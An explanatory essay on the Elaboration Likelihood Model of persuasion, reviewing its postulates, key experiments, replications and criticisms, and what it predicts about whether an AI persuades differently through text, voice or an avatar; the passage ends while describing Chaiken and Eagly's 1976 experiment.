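# Does the Elaboration Likelihood Model predict when text, voice or an avatar changes how persuasive an AI is?

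## What does the Elaboration Likelihood Model say?

The Elaboration Likelihood Model is a theory of persuasion from social psychology. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it in the late 1970s and the 1980s to explain why a feature such as an expert speaker persuades people in some settings but not others. They proposed that the effect depends on how much the audience thinks about the message. People who think about it carefully respond mostly to its arguments, while people who give it little thought respond mostly to surface features, such as the speaker's reputation or a pleasant voice.

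A persuasion evaluation tests how far an AI system can change people's attitudes or behaviour. In most of the large studies so far, participants have read the AI's words as text, but people can also talk with an AI aloud or watch an avatar (a visible, usually animated figure) speak its words. Few experiments have compared these channels directly, and those few are small. For now, we have to rely partly on theory, such as the Elaboration Likelihood Model, to predict whether results from text carry over to voice and avatars.

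Researchers usually report the result of such a test as a persuasive effect, which is the difference in attitude or behaviour between people who encountered the persuader and a control group who did not. They express it in percentage points or standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around their average.

Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, recall that when the model appeared, nearly every variable psychologists had studied had raised persuasion in some experiments, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. Even expertise, which Aristotle thought an obvious advantage, fitted this pattern. Petty and Cacioppo suspected that the experiments had mixed two kinds of attitude change.

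### Elaboration and the two routes

In the model, an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, an object or an issue. Persuasion is any change in that evaluation that results from exposure to a communication. Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the issue-relevant arguments in a message. Besides paying attention to the arguments, the person compares each one with what they already know, draws inferences and adds their own thoughts.

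Petty and Cacioppo treat elaboration as a continuum from no thought to scrutiny of every argument. Their example is a message from the US Secretary of the Treasury supporting a tax increase. One person goes to the library, consults tax attorneys, recalculates his taxes under the new rules and lists the pros and cons for himself and the country. Another backs the plan because the Secretary seems credible, and a third rejects it because he finds any tax increase unacceptable.

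Attitude change follows the central route when it comes from weighing the arguments, as in the first person's case, and the peripheral route when it comes from cues, with little weighing of the arguments. A cue is a feature, such as apparent expertise, that can persuade without the audience considering how it bears on the issue. The two routes are the ends of the continuum, and arguments and cues may both have some effect on a listener anywhere between them.

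Careful thinking needs both motivation and ability. People are more motivated when the issue affects them, when they feel responsible for the judgement, or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Ability depends on factors like prior knowledge, freedom from distraction and whether the message is comprehensible. Without both motivation and ability, people rely on cues. For example, someone who cares a great deal about a tax reform but can't understand the details may trust the most credible speaker.

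Petty and Cacioppo distinguish elaboration from mental effort. They imagine a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam. He may think hard about his answer, reasoning that "a" is seldom right and "c" has already come up twice, but none of that thinking concerns the subject of the question. Similarly, a listener who reasons that a speaker must be honest because he is arguing against his own interests has followed the peripheral route, since the reasoning is about the speaker. By that logic, a person who trusts a chatbot because it has no stake in the matter is also responding to a cue, however carefully they reasoned.

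### The seven postulates

Petty and Cacioppo set out the model in seven postulates. In plain words:

1. People want to hold correct attitudes.
2. How much they are willing and able to think about an issue, and in what way, varies with the person and the situation.
3. A variable can change attitudes by serving as an argument, by serving as a cue, or by affecting how much people think about the arguments and in which direction.
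4. Some variables affect thinking in a fairly even-handed way. When they increase scrutiny, the merits of strong arguments and the flaws of weak ones both become more apparent. When they reduce scrutiny, both become less apparent.
5. Other variables bias thinking, so that favourable thoughts come more easily than unfavourable ones, or the reverse.
6. As motivation or ability to weigh the arguments falls, cues become relatively more important. As scrutiny of the arguments rises, cues become relatively less important.
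7. Attitude changes that come mostly from weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and resist counter-persuasion better than changes that come mostly from cues.

"Correct" in the first postulate is subjective. Following the psychologist Leon Festinger, Petty and Cacioppo accept that no attitude is correct in an absolute sense, and they suspect that people regard an attitude as correct when it seems good for their physical or psychological well-being. Under the postulate, a person can want the truth, think hard and still come to the wrong view.

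The sixth postulate states the theory's central trade-off, and the word "relatively" matters because careful thinkers may still give some weight to a speaker's expertise. According to the postulate, expertise will account for less of their attitude, compared with the arguments, than it does for people who are barely thinking.

### One variable, several roles

Under the third postulate, the same variable can affect persuasion in different ways for different people. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows a couple on horseback in majestic mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. For smokers over fifty, who may worry about tar, statements about health are arguments. For teenage smokers, who may care more about looking tough, the rugged picture is the argument, because it gives them the information they want about the product.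 Non-smokers over fifty have no reason to think about the brand, so the scenery may influence them as a cue. Teenage non-smokers may be impressed by the number of reasons without reading any of them.

In the model, an argument is any information that helps a particular person judge the merits of the thing in question. It need not be reasoning, and for some people an image qualifies. Argument quality is the extent to which a message's arguments produce favourable thoughts in people who think about them carefully, so a fallacious argument counts as strong if careful readers find it convincing.

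A variable can also change how much people think about a message, and distraction is the classic example. Distracted listeners think less about the message, so a strong message becomes less persuasive. A weak message may become more persuasive, because distraction interrupts the objections listeners would otherwise raise. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an online reference article, traces this finding to experiments from 1964 and 1976 and counts it among the clearest evidence that central-route persuasion works through people's own thoughts. Researchers can also tell a variable's roles apart by comparing its effects on strong and weak messages. A simple positive cue should raise agreement with both, while a variable that changes the amount of even-handed thinking should widen or narrow the gap in agreement between them.

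People who think hard about a message can still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple choosing a first mortgage, who want the best loan from any bank, with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents. Both pairs have good reason to think hard, but one answer threatens the parents, so their thinking is likely to be biased against it. Mood can also bias thinking. In a study of pen advertisements that Simply Psychology describes, people in a good mood who thought little about the advertisement liked the pen simply because they felt good. Among people who thought more, the good mood led to more favourable thoughts about the pen itself.

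The human voice can also affect persuasion in several ways. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues (2024) note in *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* that a confident voice can prompt agreement directly, as a cue, or bias listeners' thoughts about the message and the speaker. Very fast speech, one of the signs of confidence, can make a message hard to understand and so reduce listeners' ability to process it.

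Later work added another process, validation, in which people feel more or less sure of their thoughts about a message. Briñol and Petty (2015), in *The role of elaboration and validation processes in attitude change*, place it beside elaboration as a core process in attitude change. In an experiment they published in 2003, participants nodded or shook their heads while listening to a message, supposedly to test whether their headphones were comfortable. Nodding made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, apparently because it made people more confident in their objections to the weak ones.

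All this flexibility helps the model to accommodate conflicting results, though critics complain that a researcher can pick the role after seeing the data.

### An experiment that tests the trade-off

To test the trade-off, an experimenter has to vary the cue, the quality of the arguments and the level of elaboration together. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, did this with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. The researchers told the students that the university was reviewing its academic policies, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student then listened over headphones to a recording that called for a comprehensive exam in the student's major as a graduation requirement, a proposal students were inclined to oppose.

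The experimenters varied the students' motivation through involvement, which is how much an issue matters to a person. Half the students read that the changes would take effect the following year, and the other half read that they would take effect in ten years, too late for the exam to affect them.

The cue was who had prepared the report behind the recording. Half the students were told it was the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, and the rest were told it was a class at a local high school. The same man spoke on every tape.

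The strong version used statistics and other data, including a claim that such exams had reversed a decline in achievement scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinion and anecdote. One of its arguments was that a friend of the author had taken a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic position. Petty and colleagues had pretested the arguments, classing those that drew mostly favourable thoughts as strong and those that drew mostly counterarguments as weak. Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length, because listeners can treat the number of arguments as a cue.

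Afterwards the students rated the exam proposal on two scales, and the experimenters standardised and averaged the ratings. The scores below are roughly in standard deviations, and a higher score means a more favourable attitude.

| | Strong arguments, expert source | Strong arguments, non-expert source | Weak arguments, expert source | Weak arguments, non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High involvement | 0.64 | 0.61 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
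| Low involvement | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

On average, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 among highly involved students, and the expert source beat the high-school class by only about 0.1. Among students with little at stake, strong arguments had a smaller advantage, about 0.3, and the expert source had a larger one, about 0.7.

Statisticians call this kind of result an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In an experiment of this size, the test statistic, F, has to exceed about 3.91 for an interaction to be significant at the usual 5% level. F was 6.05 for the interaction of involvement with argument quality, but only 3.92 for the interaction of involvement with expertise. Because the second result barely passed the threshold and each group had only about 18 students, the experiment is weak evidence for the half of the prediction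 that concerns cues.

About two years after the experiment, Petty and colleagues surveyed 18 students who had heard no message, and their average score was −0.18. Only two of the eight experimental groups differed significantly from that baseline, and both were highly involved students who had heard strong arguments. At low involvement, the source affected scores, but neither group with an expert source differed significantly from the baseline. Part of the difference between sources came from students who reacted against the high-school class, although that shift was not significant either.

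Students rated the speaker's qualifications 1.1 points higher on an 11-point scale when the report came from the Carnegie Commission, and 2.7 points higher when the arguments were strong. Argument quality therefore affected the speaker's apparent expertise more than the expert label did, which suggests that cues and arguments are hard to separate even in a controlled experiment. Memory seems to have played little part in persuasion. Involvement did not affect how many arguments students could recall, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement. Agreement apparently depended on what students thought of the arguments, as the model requires.

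Every student in the main experiment heard a voice, so we can't use the results to compare voice with text. Students rated the quality of the speaker's voice as part of the cover story, and those ratings were almost uncorrelated with agreement (0.04). But they all heard the same man, and a different speaker's voice might have mattered more.

### Later tests

Many experiments have followed this template. According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Carpenter covered 134 effects and broadly confirmed the model's central prediction. Large replications have had more mixed results. They used a design similar to the 1981 one, but measured need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking) instead of assigning people to high or low involvement. The model predicts that people who enjoy thinking will be more sensitive to the difference between strong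 and weak arguments.

*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 2,365 participants in many laboratories. Participants found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, but the difference did not reliably depend on need for cognition. *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, FORRT's entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

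Luttrell, Petty and Xu then argued that the procedure had been at fault, and in 2017 they found the expected interaction using a revised one. Another team repeated their study at nine sites with 1,219 participants and reported the results in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*. The interaction appeared again under the revised procedure, but it was much smaller. The effect size (f²) was 0.025, just above the conventional threshold for a small effect.

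In the replication analysis *Does Traditional Advertising Theory Apply to the Digital World?*, Kerr, Schultz and colleagues question the model's relevance to digital advertising.

The interaction between elaboration and argument quality is probably real but modest, and sensitive to how researchers set up the experiment. An experiment testing the model on AI would need a little over 300 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as small as the one at the nine sites. If a smaller experiment finds no interaction, that is only weak evidence against the model.

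### What each route leaves behind

The seventh postulate concerns what happens after the message ends. A person on the central route repeatedly checks new arguments against what they already know about the issue. Petty and Cacioppo expect this to strengthen the links between the person's beliefs and make the attitude easier to bring to mind. An attitude that comes to mind easily is more likely to last and to guide behaviour, and the person can use their well-organised knowledge to answer later attacks on it. On the peripheral route, the person may consult that knowledge only once, to attach a good or bad feeling to the issue, or not at all.

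Confidence may add to the difference. People who remember thinking a question through may trust their conclusion more, so they may be slower to give it up and more likely to act on it.

The experiment with the exam proposal could not test any of this because the students gave their opinions straight after the recording. The paper relied instead on Cialdini, Petty and Cacioppo's review of earlier research, which concluded that attitude changes through the central route tended to last and predict behaviour, while those through the peripheral route tended to fade.

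The prediction that attitude change lasts longer through the central route assumes that both routes have changed attitudes by the same amount. A small change through the central route need not outlast a large one through the peripheral route. Petty and Cacioppo also allow that enough exposures to a cue may produce a lasting attitude, which is one reason advertisers and political campaigns repeat their messages.

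A short-lived attitude can still do harm if it lasts long enough to affect a vote or a purchase. The decision may then give the person a reason to think about the issue. Petty and Cacioppo point out that someone who has just voted for a candidate may pay closer attention to later information about that candidate. In this way, a person can later gain arguments for an attitude that began with a cue.

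The timing of measurement therefore matters when comparing channels. Suppose a text chatbot and a talking avatar shift opinion equally by the end of a conversation, the chatbot mainly through its arguments and the avatar mainly through its manner. The model predicts that the two groups' opinions will differ a month later, but a questionnaire given only at the end of the conversation would not detect this difference.

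## What does the model predict for text, voice and avatars?

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* contains no separate rule for print, sound or film. Petty and Cacioppo list the channel alongside the source, the message, the recipient and the context, and they expect all of these to play the roles in the third postulate, as arguments, as cues or as influences on thinking. The chapter opens with New Year's Day 1986, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev appeared on television in each other's countries, and asks whether the effect depended mainly on the substance of the messages or on the speakers' appearance and demeanour.

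The model alone therefore doesn't predict whether an AI will persuade more by voice or by text. We first have to decide what a voice or a face does in each of those roles. Some of those decisions rest on experiments and others are guesses, so a failed prediction may only mean that a guess was wrong.

### Ability to think

Readers can slow down at a difficult sentence, go back to an earlier claim, or stop and think. Listeners have to keep up with the speaker, so they may miss one argument while looking for the flaw in the last. Speech should therefore lower people's ability to weigh arguments, especially when they are long or full of figures.

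Listening can take more effort without producing more elaboration. Petty and Cacioppo imagine two groups reading the same text about an issue that matters to them, but one group's copy has interfering labels scattered through it. That group has to work harder to read the text and is less able to judge its arguments. A fast or unclear synthetic voice could have the same effect.

In a 1976 study of distraction, Petty, Wells and Brock tested what happens when people's ability to think about a message falls. Students listened over headphones to either strong or weak arguments for higher tuition fees at their university. While they listened, they had to record where an X appeared on a screen. Some students saw no X, and others saw one about every three seconds.

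This experiment helped show that distraction makes strong messages less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive. In the thoughts that students listed afterwards, distraction reduced favourable thoughts about the strong message and counterarguments to the weak one. The researchers were also testing a rival explanation, that people who struggle to hear an unwelcome message justify the effort by agreeing with it. If that were true, distraction should have increased agreement with both versions.

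Chaiken (1980) cites this work as an example of a systematic view of persuasion, in which people decide whether to agree by understanding and evaluating the arguments. Chaiken groups it with research in which people who understood the arguments better often changed their opinions more. The two findings are compatible because understanding a good argument makes it more persuasive, while thinking critically about a bad one makes it less persuasive.

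Everyone in the distraction experiment heard the message, so the idea that speech lowers ability compared with text is only an inference from the results. Experiments on print, audio and video test it more directly. The inference may also be weaker for a conversation with an AI than for a recording, because a user can interrupt the AI, ask it to repeat a point or take time before answering. Time seems to make a difference. In a later experiment, distraction no longer changed how much argument strength mattered when people had longer to think about the message.

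Circumstances can also reverse the prediction. Someone who has difficulty reading may follow a spoken argument better than a written one. But people often use voice assistants while they drive or cook, and are then distracted just as people were in the laboratory.

According to Petty and Cacioppo, a person who can't weigh a message at the time may be able to later, and may then change their attitude through the central route. But they have to work from the arguments they remember. If those are mostly the ones on their own side, or the weakest ones on the other side, their later thinking will probably be biased. A text user can reopen the conversation to check the arguments, but a voice user needs a transcript to do that.

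### Motivation to think

Voice and avatars may also change how much people want to think. A voice can create social presence, the feeling of dealing with another being rather than a device, and a face may create even more of it. People who feel that someone is waiting for their reply may follow the arguments more closely.

*Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) describes a 1983 study by Puckett and colleagues in which people processed arguments more carefully when they came from a socially attractive source. People agreed more with the attractive source than with an unattractive one when the arguments were strong, and less when the arguments were weak. If an avatar also motivated people to process arguments more carefully, it would make an AI more persuasive when its arguments were strong and less persuasive when they were weak. But the study is only suggestive evidence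 about avatars, because social presence isn't the same as attractiveness.

Social presence could also make people think less about the issue, because they are paying attention to the speaker's expression or wondering what the speaker thinks of them. Or it could make them defensive. According to Petty, as quoted by Kruglanski and Thompson, people who feel their freedom to hold a view is threatened may process a message defensively. A lifelike avatar that keeps arguing may provoke this reaction more easily than text.

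The model therefore does not predict whether an avatar will increase or decrease elaboration. Researchers have to measure the effect for each avatar, and it may differ between a cheerful cartoon and a realistic human face.

### Voice and face as cues, arguments and sources of bias

When people are barely thinking about the issue, a pleasant voice or a trustworthy face may be enough to make them agree, while a stilted voice or an unsettling face could make the message less persuasive. An experiment that compares text with one avatar therefore also tests the quality of that avatar's design.

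The same feature should work differently at different levels of elaboration. In Kruglanski and Thompson's summary of the model, for example, a source's attractiveness serves as a cue when elaboration is low. At an intermediate level, where people are unsure whether a message deserves their attention, attractiveness can affect how much they think about it. When elaboration is high, people may treat attractiveness as an argument, as when a beautiful person advertises a beauty product and viewers infer that the product helped.

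As with the cigarette advertisement, what counts as an argument depends on the person. In Snyder and DeBono's 1985 studies, people who cared a lot about the image they convey offered to pay more for a product when its advertisement appealed to image, while people who cared less about their image offered more when the advertisement described the product's qualities.

By the same reasoning, someone choosing an AI companion may treat its voice as an argument, because the voice is part of what they would get. If the AI is discussing tax policy instead, its voice has no bearing on the merits of the policy.

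A voice may also bias the thoughts of people who are thinking hard. A warm delivery could make favourable thoughts about a policy come more easily, without reducing the number of thoughts. A careful listener would then favour the policy more, and could honestly report that the arguments had been convincing.

It is less clear how much a voice should lose its force as a cue when people think carefully. Most evidence on this point comes from brief cues, like the one-line statement that the Carnegie Commission had prepared a report. A voice lasts as long as the message does. Kruglanski and Thompson list four explanations that Petty offered in 1994 for why cues matter less at high elaboration:

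- People who are absorbed in the arguments have the cue less in mind when they give their opinion.
- The cue has an initial effect, but the arguments then drown it out or undermine it.
- People think less about the cue, so they evaluate it less extremely.
- People notice the cue but give it little weight because they consider it irrelevant.

All four lead to the same prediction for a brief label, but they may not for a voice. If careful thinkers neglect a cue because they have forgotten it, a voice they have just been hearing should keep more of its influence than a label they read ten minutes ago. If they discount the cue as irrelevant, how long they hear the voice should make little difference.

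### A worked example

A simple formula can show how elaboration and cues combine. It is a simplification for illustration, and Petty and Cacioppo did not propose it:

change = e·q + (1 − e)·c

Here *e* is elaboration, from 0 (no thought about the arguments) to 1 (complete scrutiny), *q* is argument quality, and *c* is the value of the cues. The formula gives the change in attitude, in arbitrary units. It expresses the sixth postulate's trade-off between arguments and cues.

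Suppose strong arguments have a quality of 10 and weak ones a quality of −2, because people who examine the weak ones mostly object to them. Text allows a lot of elaboration (0.8) but supplies few cues (1), while voice allows less elaboration (0.6) but supplies better cues (4). For a strong message, text then gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and voice gives 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6.

The table adds two imaginary avatars with the same cue value. One distracts people from the arguments, and the other engages them.

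| Channel | e | c | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap between strong and weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 | 1 | 8.2 | −1.4 | 9.6 |
| Voice | 0.6 | 4 | 7.6 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| Distracting avatar | 0.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Engaging avatar | 0.7 | 5 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 8.4 |

Voice scores 0.6 lower than text when the arguments are strong and 1.8 higher when they are weak. With these numbers, the two channels are equally persuasive when argument quality is 7. Text is more persuasive above that point and voice below it.

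The interaction between channel and argument quality is the difference between the two channel effects: −0.6 − 1.8 = −2.4. The cue values don't affect it, because each channel's cues add the same amount to a strong message as to a weak one and so cancel out when we subtract. The interaction therefore equals the difference in elaboration multiplied by the difference in argument quality: (0.6 − 0.8) × (10 − (−2)) = −2.4.

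The average effect of the channel is harder to interpret because it combines the effects of elaboration and cues. In this example, voice scores 0.6 higher than text when averaged over the two messages. If the voice were less appealing, with a cue value of 2.5, the average difference would be zero, and an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the channel made no difference. But voice would still score 1.2 lower than text with strong arguments and 1.2 higher with weak ones, an unchanged interaction of −2.4.

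A test that uses only strong arguments could also mislead. In the example, it would show that voice is slightly less persuasive than text, even though voice helps an AI with weak arguments.

The two avatars differ only in their effect on elaboration. Compared with voice alone, the distracting avatar increases persuasion by 1.1 with weak arguments and reduces it by 0.1 with strong ones, while the engaging avatar increases it by 0.9 with strong arguments and reduces it by 0.3 with weak ones. The model can explain either result, so researchers need evidence about elaboration that doesn't come from the attitudes to test it.

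The formula leaves out biased thinking. If a warm voice made people's thoughts about every argument more favourable by the same amount, it would raise agreement with strong and weak messages equally. Researchers couldn't distinguish this from the effect of a cue on an attitude scale, so they would have to examine people's thoughts. Attitude scales also have a limited range. If strong messages bring nearly everyone close to the maximum in both channels, the scale will hide part of the difference between the channels.

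### Results that would count for and against the model

The comparisons below assume that the AI delivers the same words in each condition and that researchers measure elaboration separately, for example by asking participants to list their thoughts.

| Comparison | Result that fits the model | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak scripts in text and in a voice that lowers elaboration | The gap between strong and weak is smaller in voice | The gap is as large in voice, or larger |
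| A voice with and without pause and replay controls, where the controls increase elaboration | The controls widen the gap between strong and weak scripts | The gap stays the same or narrows |
| A voice with and without an avatar that increases elaboration | The avatar widens the gap | The avatar helps strong and weak scripts equally |
| A pleasant voice and a flat voice, at high and low involvement | The pleasant voice helps more at low involvement | It helps as much at high involvement, or more |
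| Opinions a month after two equal changes, one based on arguments and one on the speaker's manner | The change based on manner fades more | It lasts as long, or longer |

The model excludes only certain combinations of results. It allows an overall advantage for either voice or text, because a large enough cue effect can outweigh a loss of elaboration, so neither column lists such an advantage. It also allows an avatar to help strong and weak scripts equally, provided the avatar leaves elaboration unchanged.

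If voice and text show the same gap between strong and weak scripts, defenders of the model can suggest that voice didn't lower elaboration. That explanation is reasonable if participants in both groups listed similar numbers of thoughts about the arguments. If the voice group listed far fewer, the result is a real problem for the model, at least if the experiment was large enough to detect the predicted interaction.

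In the fourth comparison, a pleasant voice might help persuade highly involved listeners as much as uninvolved ones. A defender of the model could still explain that result by saying that the voice worked as a cue for the uninvolved listeners and biased the thoughts of the involved ones. Again, only evidence about what people were thinking can show whether that explanation is right.

### Is argument quality circular?

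Researchers need to know which arguments are strong in all these tests. They usually judge this from people's thoughts in a pretest, as in the experiment on the exam proposal. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* points out that researchers frequently do this instead of applying independent criteria for a good argument. The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe has criticised the practice because it makes one of the model's main findings close to true by definition. If strong arguments are defined as those that persuade people who think carefully, finding that they persuade careful thinkers shows nothing new.

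The pretest also doesn't show why an argument is weak. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* examines weak arguments from actual studies and finds that they have different faults. Some describe less favourable consequences than the strong versions do, and others describe consequences that don't matter to the participants. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, concluded from an experiment that earlier studies had confounded the strength of an argument with its valence. Roughly, valence is how good or bad the claimed consequence would be, and strength is how convincingly the argument connects that consequence to the proposal.

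The distinction could matter for voice because a listener can tell at once that a tax reform would cost him money, but needs more time to notice that the figures behind the claim come from a single unusual year. If speech interferes mainly with the slower judgement, a study whose weak script describes worse consequences might find no difference between voice and text. A study whose weak script relies on worse evidence might find a clear difference, even though both scripts had passed the same pretest.

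One remedy is to judge arguments by standards that don't depend on how an audience reacts. O'Keefe suggested in 1995 that this could reveal which features of the messages produce the effects. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) follows this suggestion and describes a method by Schellens and Verhoeven that sorts arguments into types, each with its own questions for evaluating them. In an argument from explanation, for instance, A generally explains B and B is the case, so A is probably the case too. One of the questions for this type is whether there are reasons to doubt B.

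Petty and colleagues have answered this criticism by defending argument quality as a tool for measuring how much people think. They reason that if people respond differently to strong and weak messages, they must be giving the arguments some weight, whatever makes the strong ones strong. Areni, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, accepts that researchers have generally used argument quality this way, but regards it as a convenient workaround that leaves marketers without a theory of how to write a good argument.

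The reply resolves part of the circularity problem. Given the pretest, we should expect strong arguments to do better than weak ones among people who think about them. But the pretest can't show that a second task, or a spoken delivery, will make people respond less to the difference between strong and weak arguments. In the distraction experiment, agreement could have risen for both messages, which would have counted against the model. The circularity therefore limits what the model can explain about arguments more than what it can predict about channels.

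Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis also supports the model with evidence from more than one laboratory, but pooling studies can't remove a problem that most of them share. The analysis examined argument quality, so it gives little direct support to the claim that cues matter less as elaboration rises. Predictions about a pleasant voice depend on that claim.

### Too many roles?

Critics also complain that researchers can pick a variable's role after seeing the data. For example, if a friendly avatar increases agreement, researchers can call it a cue. If it increases agreement only with strong arguments, they can say it made people think more. If it reduces agreement with everything, they can say it biased people's thinking against the message.

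Petty and colleagues reply that the roles depend on the level of elaboration, which a researcher can set in advance. Their 1993 research on mood, including the study of pen advertisements, fits this reply because how a good mood worked depended on how much people were thinking. Kruglanski and Thompson add that a good mood can reduce the amount of thinking when elaboration is moderate. Researchers should therefore be able to tell which process was at work from the pattern of thoughts and attitudes.

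The model is testable when elaboration is very high or very low. A researcher can give some participants a personal stake in a policy and plenty of time, and give others no stake and a second task. The model predicts that a voice will affect the first group mainly through their thoughts about the issue, and the second mainly as a cue. Its predictions are less well defined for moderate elaboration, because no standard scale shows where that begins. Most casual conversations with a chatbot probably fall in that range, so the model is least precise where many people would like to use it.

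### When cues and arguments add up

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken developed the heuristic-systematic model, the main alternative that also has two kinds of processing. Systematic processing resembles the central route. In heuristic processing, people apply simple rules they have learned, such as "experts are usually right". In a 1980 article, Chaiken suggested that such a rule can make people accept a conclusion without affecting how well they take in the arguments or whether they accept them.

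The two models largely agree, but the heuristic-systematic model puts more emphasis on both kinds of processing happening together. Kruglanski and Thompson describe a later version in which involvement can even increase the use of rules, because people who care about an issue look harder for any helpful information. They cite a 1988 study by Sorrentino and colleagues in which one group, participants high in a trait called certainty orientation, were influenced more by an expert source when the issue was personally relevant.

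For channels, this means a good voice could add to a good argument instead of competing with it. Suppose cues always keep their full weight, so the illustrative formula becomes change = e·q + c. With the earlier numbers, text gives 9.0 for strong arguments and −0.6 for weak ones, and voice gives 10.0 and 2.8. Voice is now more persuasive in both cases, by 1.0 for strong arguments and 3.4 for weak ones, but the interaction is still 1.0 − 3.4 = −2.4.

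An experiment that varied only the channel and the quality of the arguments therefore couldn't distinguish between these two versions. The interaction would show that voice made people respond less to the arguments, which both versions allow. To test whether careful thinking weakens cues, researchers would have to vary the voice itself, for example by making it pleasant or flat, and compare people with high and low involvement.

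Chaiken's model also includes motives besides accuracy. People may want to defend a view they already hold or manage the impression they make on others. Impression management could be especially relevant to avatars, because someone facing a lifelike figure may say they agree out of politeness without changing their mind. A questionnaire completed after the avatar has gone would be a better test of persuasion than an answer given to the avatar.

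In *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, Stiff raised a different objection to the Elaboration Likelihood Model. Stiff preferred the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of attention, in which people can devote more mental capacity to a task when it demands more. Someone interested in an issue might then pay more attention to the arguments and to the speaker at the same time. Petty and three colleagues answered in 1987 that Stiff had read the trade-off too strictly, since the model had never limited people to one kind of information. The wording of the sixth postulate supports them, because it concerns only the relative importance of cues. But under that reading, an avatar that increased attention to both the arguments and the speaker would no longer be clear evidence against the model.

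### A single route

Kruglanski and Thompson go further and question whether there are two routes at all. In their unimodel, arguments and cues are both evidence from which people draw conclusions. One listener may conclude that a policy is probably good because an expert supports it and experts are usually right. Another may reach the same conclusion because the policy would cut waiting times and shorter waits are good. Both listeners combine evidence with an existing belief to reach a conclusion, and Kruglanski and Thompson see no difference in the underlying process.

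One explanation for the results of the earlier experiments is how difficult the evidence was to process. In the 1981 experiment on the exam proposal, for example, the information about the speaker was a short description, while the arguments filled a whole recording. Students with little at stake may have used the description because it was easy to process, not because it was about the speaker. If so, a short and obvious argument should also influence people who are barely thinking, and a long, complicated account of the speaker's qualifications should mostly influence people who are thinking hard.

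The unimodel therefore leads to a different prediction for voice. If an AI supports its case with a detailed account of its own record on similar questions, including how often it was right and on which topics, that account should be less persuasive when heard than when read, just as a detailed argument would be. A simple argument, such as that a plan would save each household money, should be almost as persuasive in voice as in text. Researchers could test this by having an AI present short and long versions of both its record and its argument, each in text and in voice.

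Petty, Wheeler and Bizer defended the two routes in the same journal in 1999, arguing that Kruglanski and Thompson had mistaken a distinction between processes for one between kinds of content. In the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a feature of the source can serve as an argument when it bears on the merits of the case, as the beauty advertisement shows, so source information isn't tied to the peripheral route. Many experiments, however, have used the source as the cue and the message as the arguments. The dispute matters for comparing channels because, if the cues are always brief and the arguments always long, the results can't distinguish a loss of elaboration about the issue from a general difficulty with long material.

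### When the persuader adapts

All of these theories are about how a person processes a message. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) considers that focus too narrow for AI systems that generate their own words and behaviour. It proposes a model that begins with what the system knows about itself, the user and the situation. That knowledge shapes how the system tries to persuade, which affects the user's response.

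Their point suggests that argument quality may change with the channel in a live conversation, whereas the worked example assumes it stays the same. A system that hears hesitation in a user's voice could change its argument, and one that has to speak may make shorter points than it would in writing. Vonschallen and colleagues also note that researchers can't control such a system's behaviour directly, as they could with a scripted robot, because its output varies between conversations. Researchers can only influence it, for example through the prompt or training data.

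An experimenter can avoid this problem by having the AI write one script and presenting it as text, as speech and through an avatar. That would isolate the channel's effect on the audience, but it would leave out the channel's effect on which arguments the AI chooses, which people would also encounter in ordinary use.

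## Did the channel matter as predicted when people were the persuaders?

In 1934, a researcher named Wilke presented college students with ten-minute arguments about war, the distribution of wealth, birth control and God. Some students heard the speaker in person, some heard the speech through a loudspeaker and others read a copy. The live speeches shifted opinions most and the printed ones least, but none of the average shifts was statistically reliable. In 1952, Haugh found that students understood a text about minority groups better when they read it, but became slightly more favourable to those groups when they heard it.

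Chaiken (1975) reviews this early work in *An information-processing analysis of the effects of communication modality on opinion change*, and thinks the evidence that speech persuades better is weaker than previous reviewers had suggested. The psychologist William McGuire had already proposed an explanation for results like Haugh's. In his account, a message persuades people only if they take it in and then accept it. If readers take in more but listeners change their minds more, listeners must be readier to accept what they hear.

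### An easy message and a difficult one

Chaiken tested this idea in a master's thesis by varying how hard the message was to understand. Chaiken published the experiment in 1976 with Alice Eagly, who had chaired the thesis committee.

The 252 students in the main experiment, at the University of Massachusetts, believed they were evaluating a law school's training programme. They read about a company that had not paid its workers a Christmas bonus, then received a law student's case for the company as a transcript, an audio recording or a video. The case was written in either easy language, averaging about 20 words a sentence, or difficult language, averaging about 30 and using rarer words, such as "wage accretion" for "wage increase". Every version took about seven minutes and made the same three arguments. Another 47 students gave their opinions without receiving the case.

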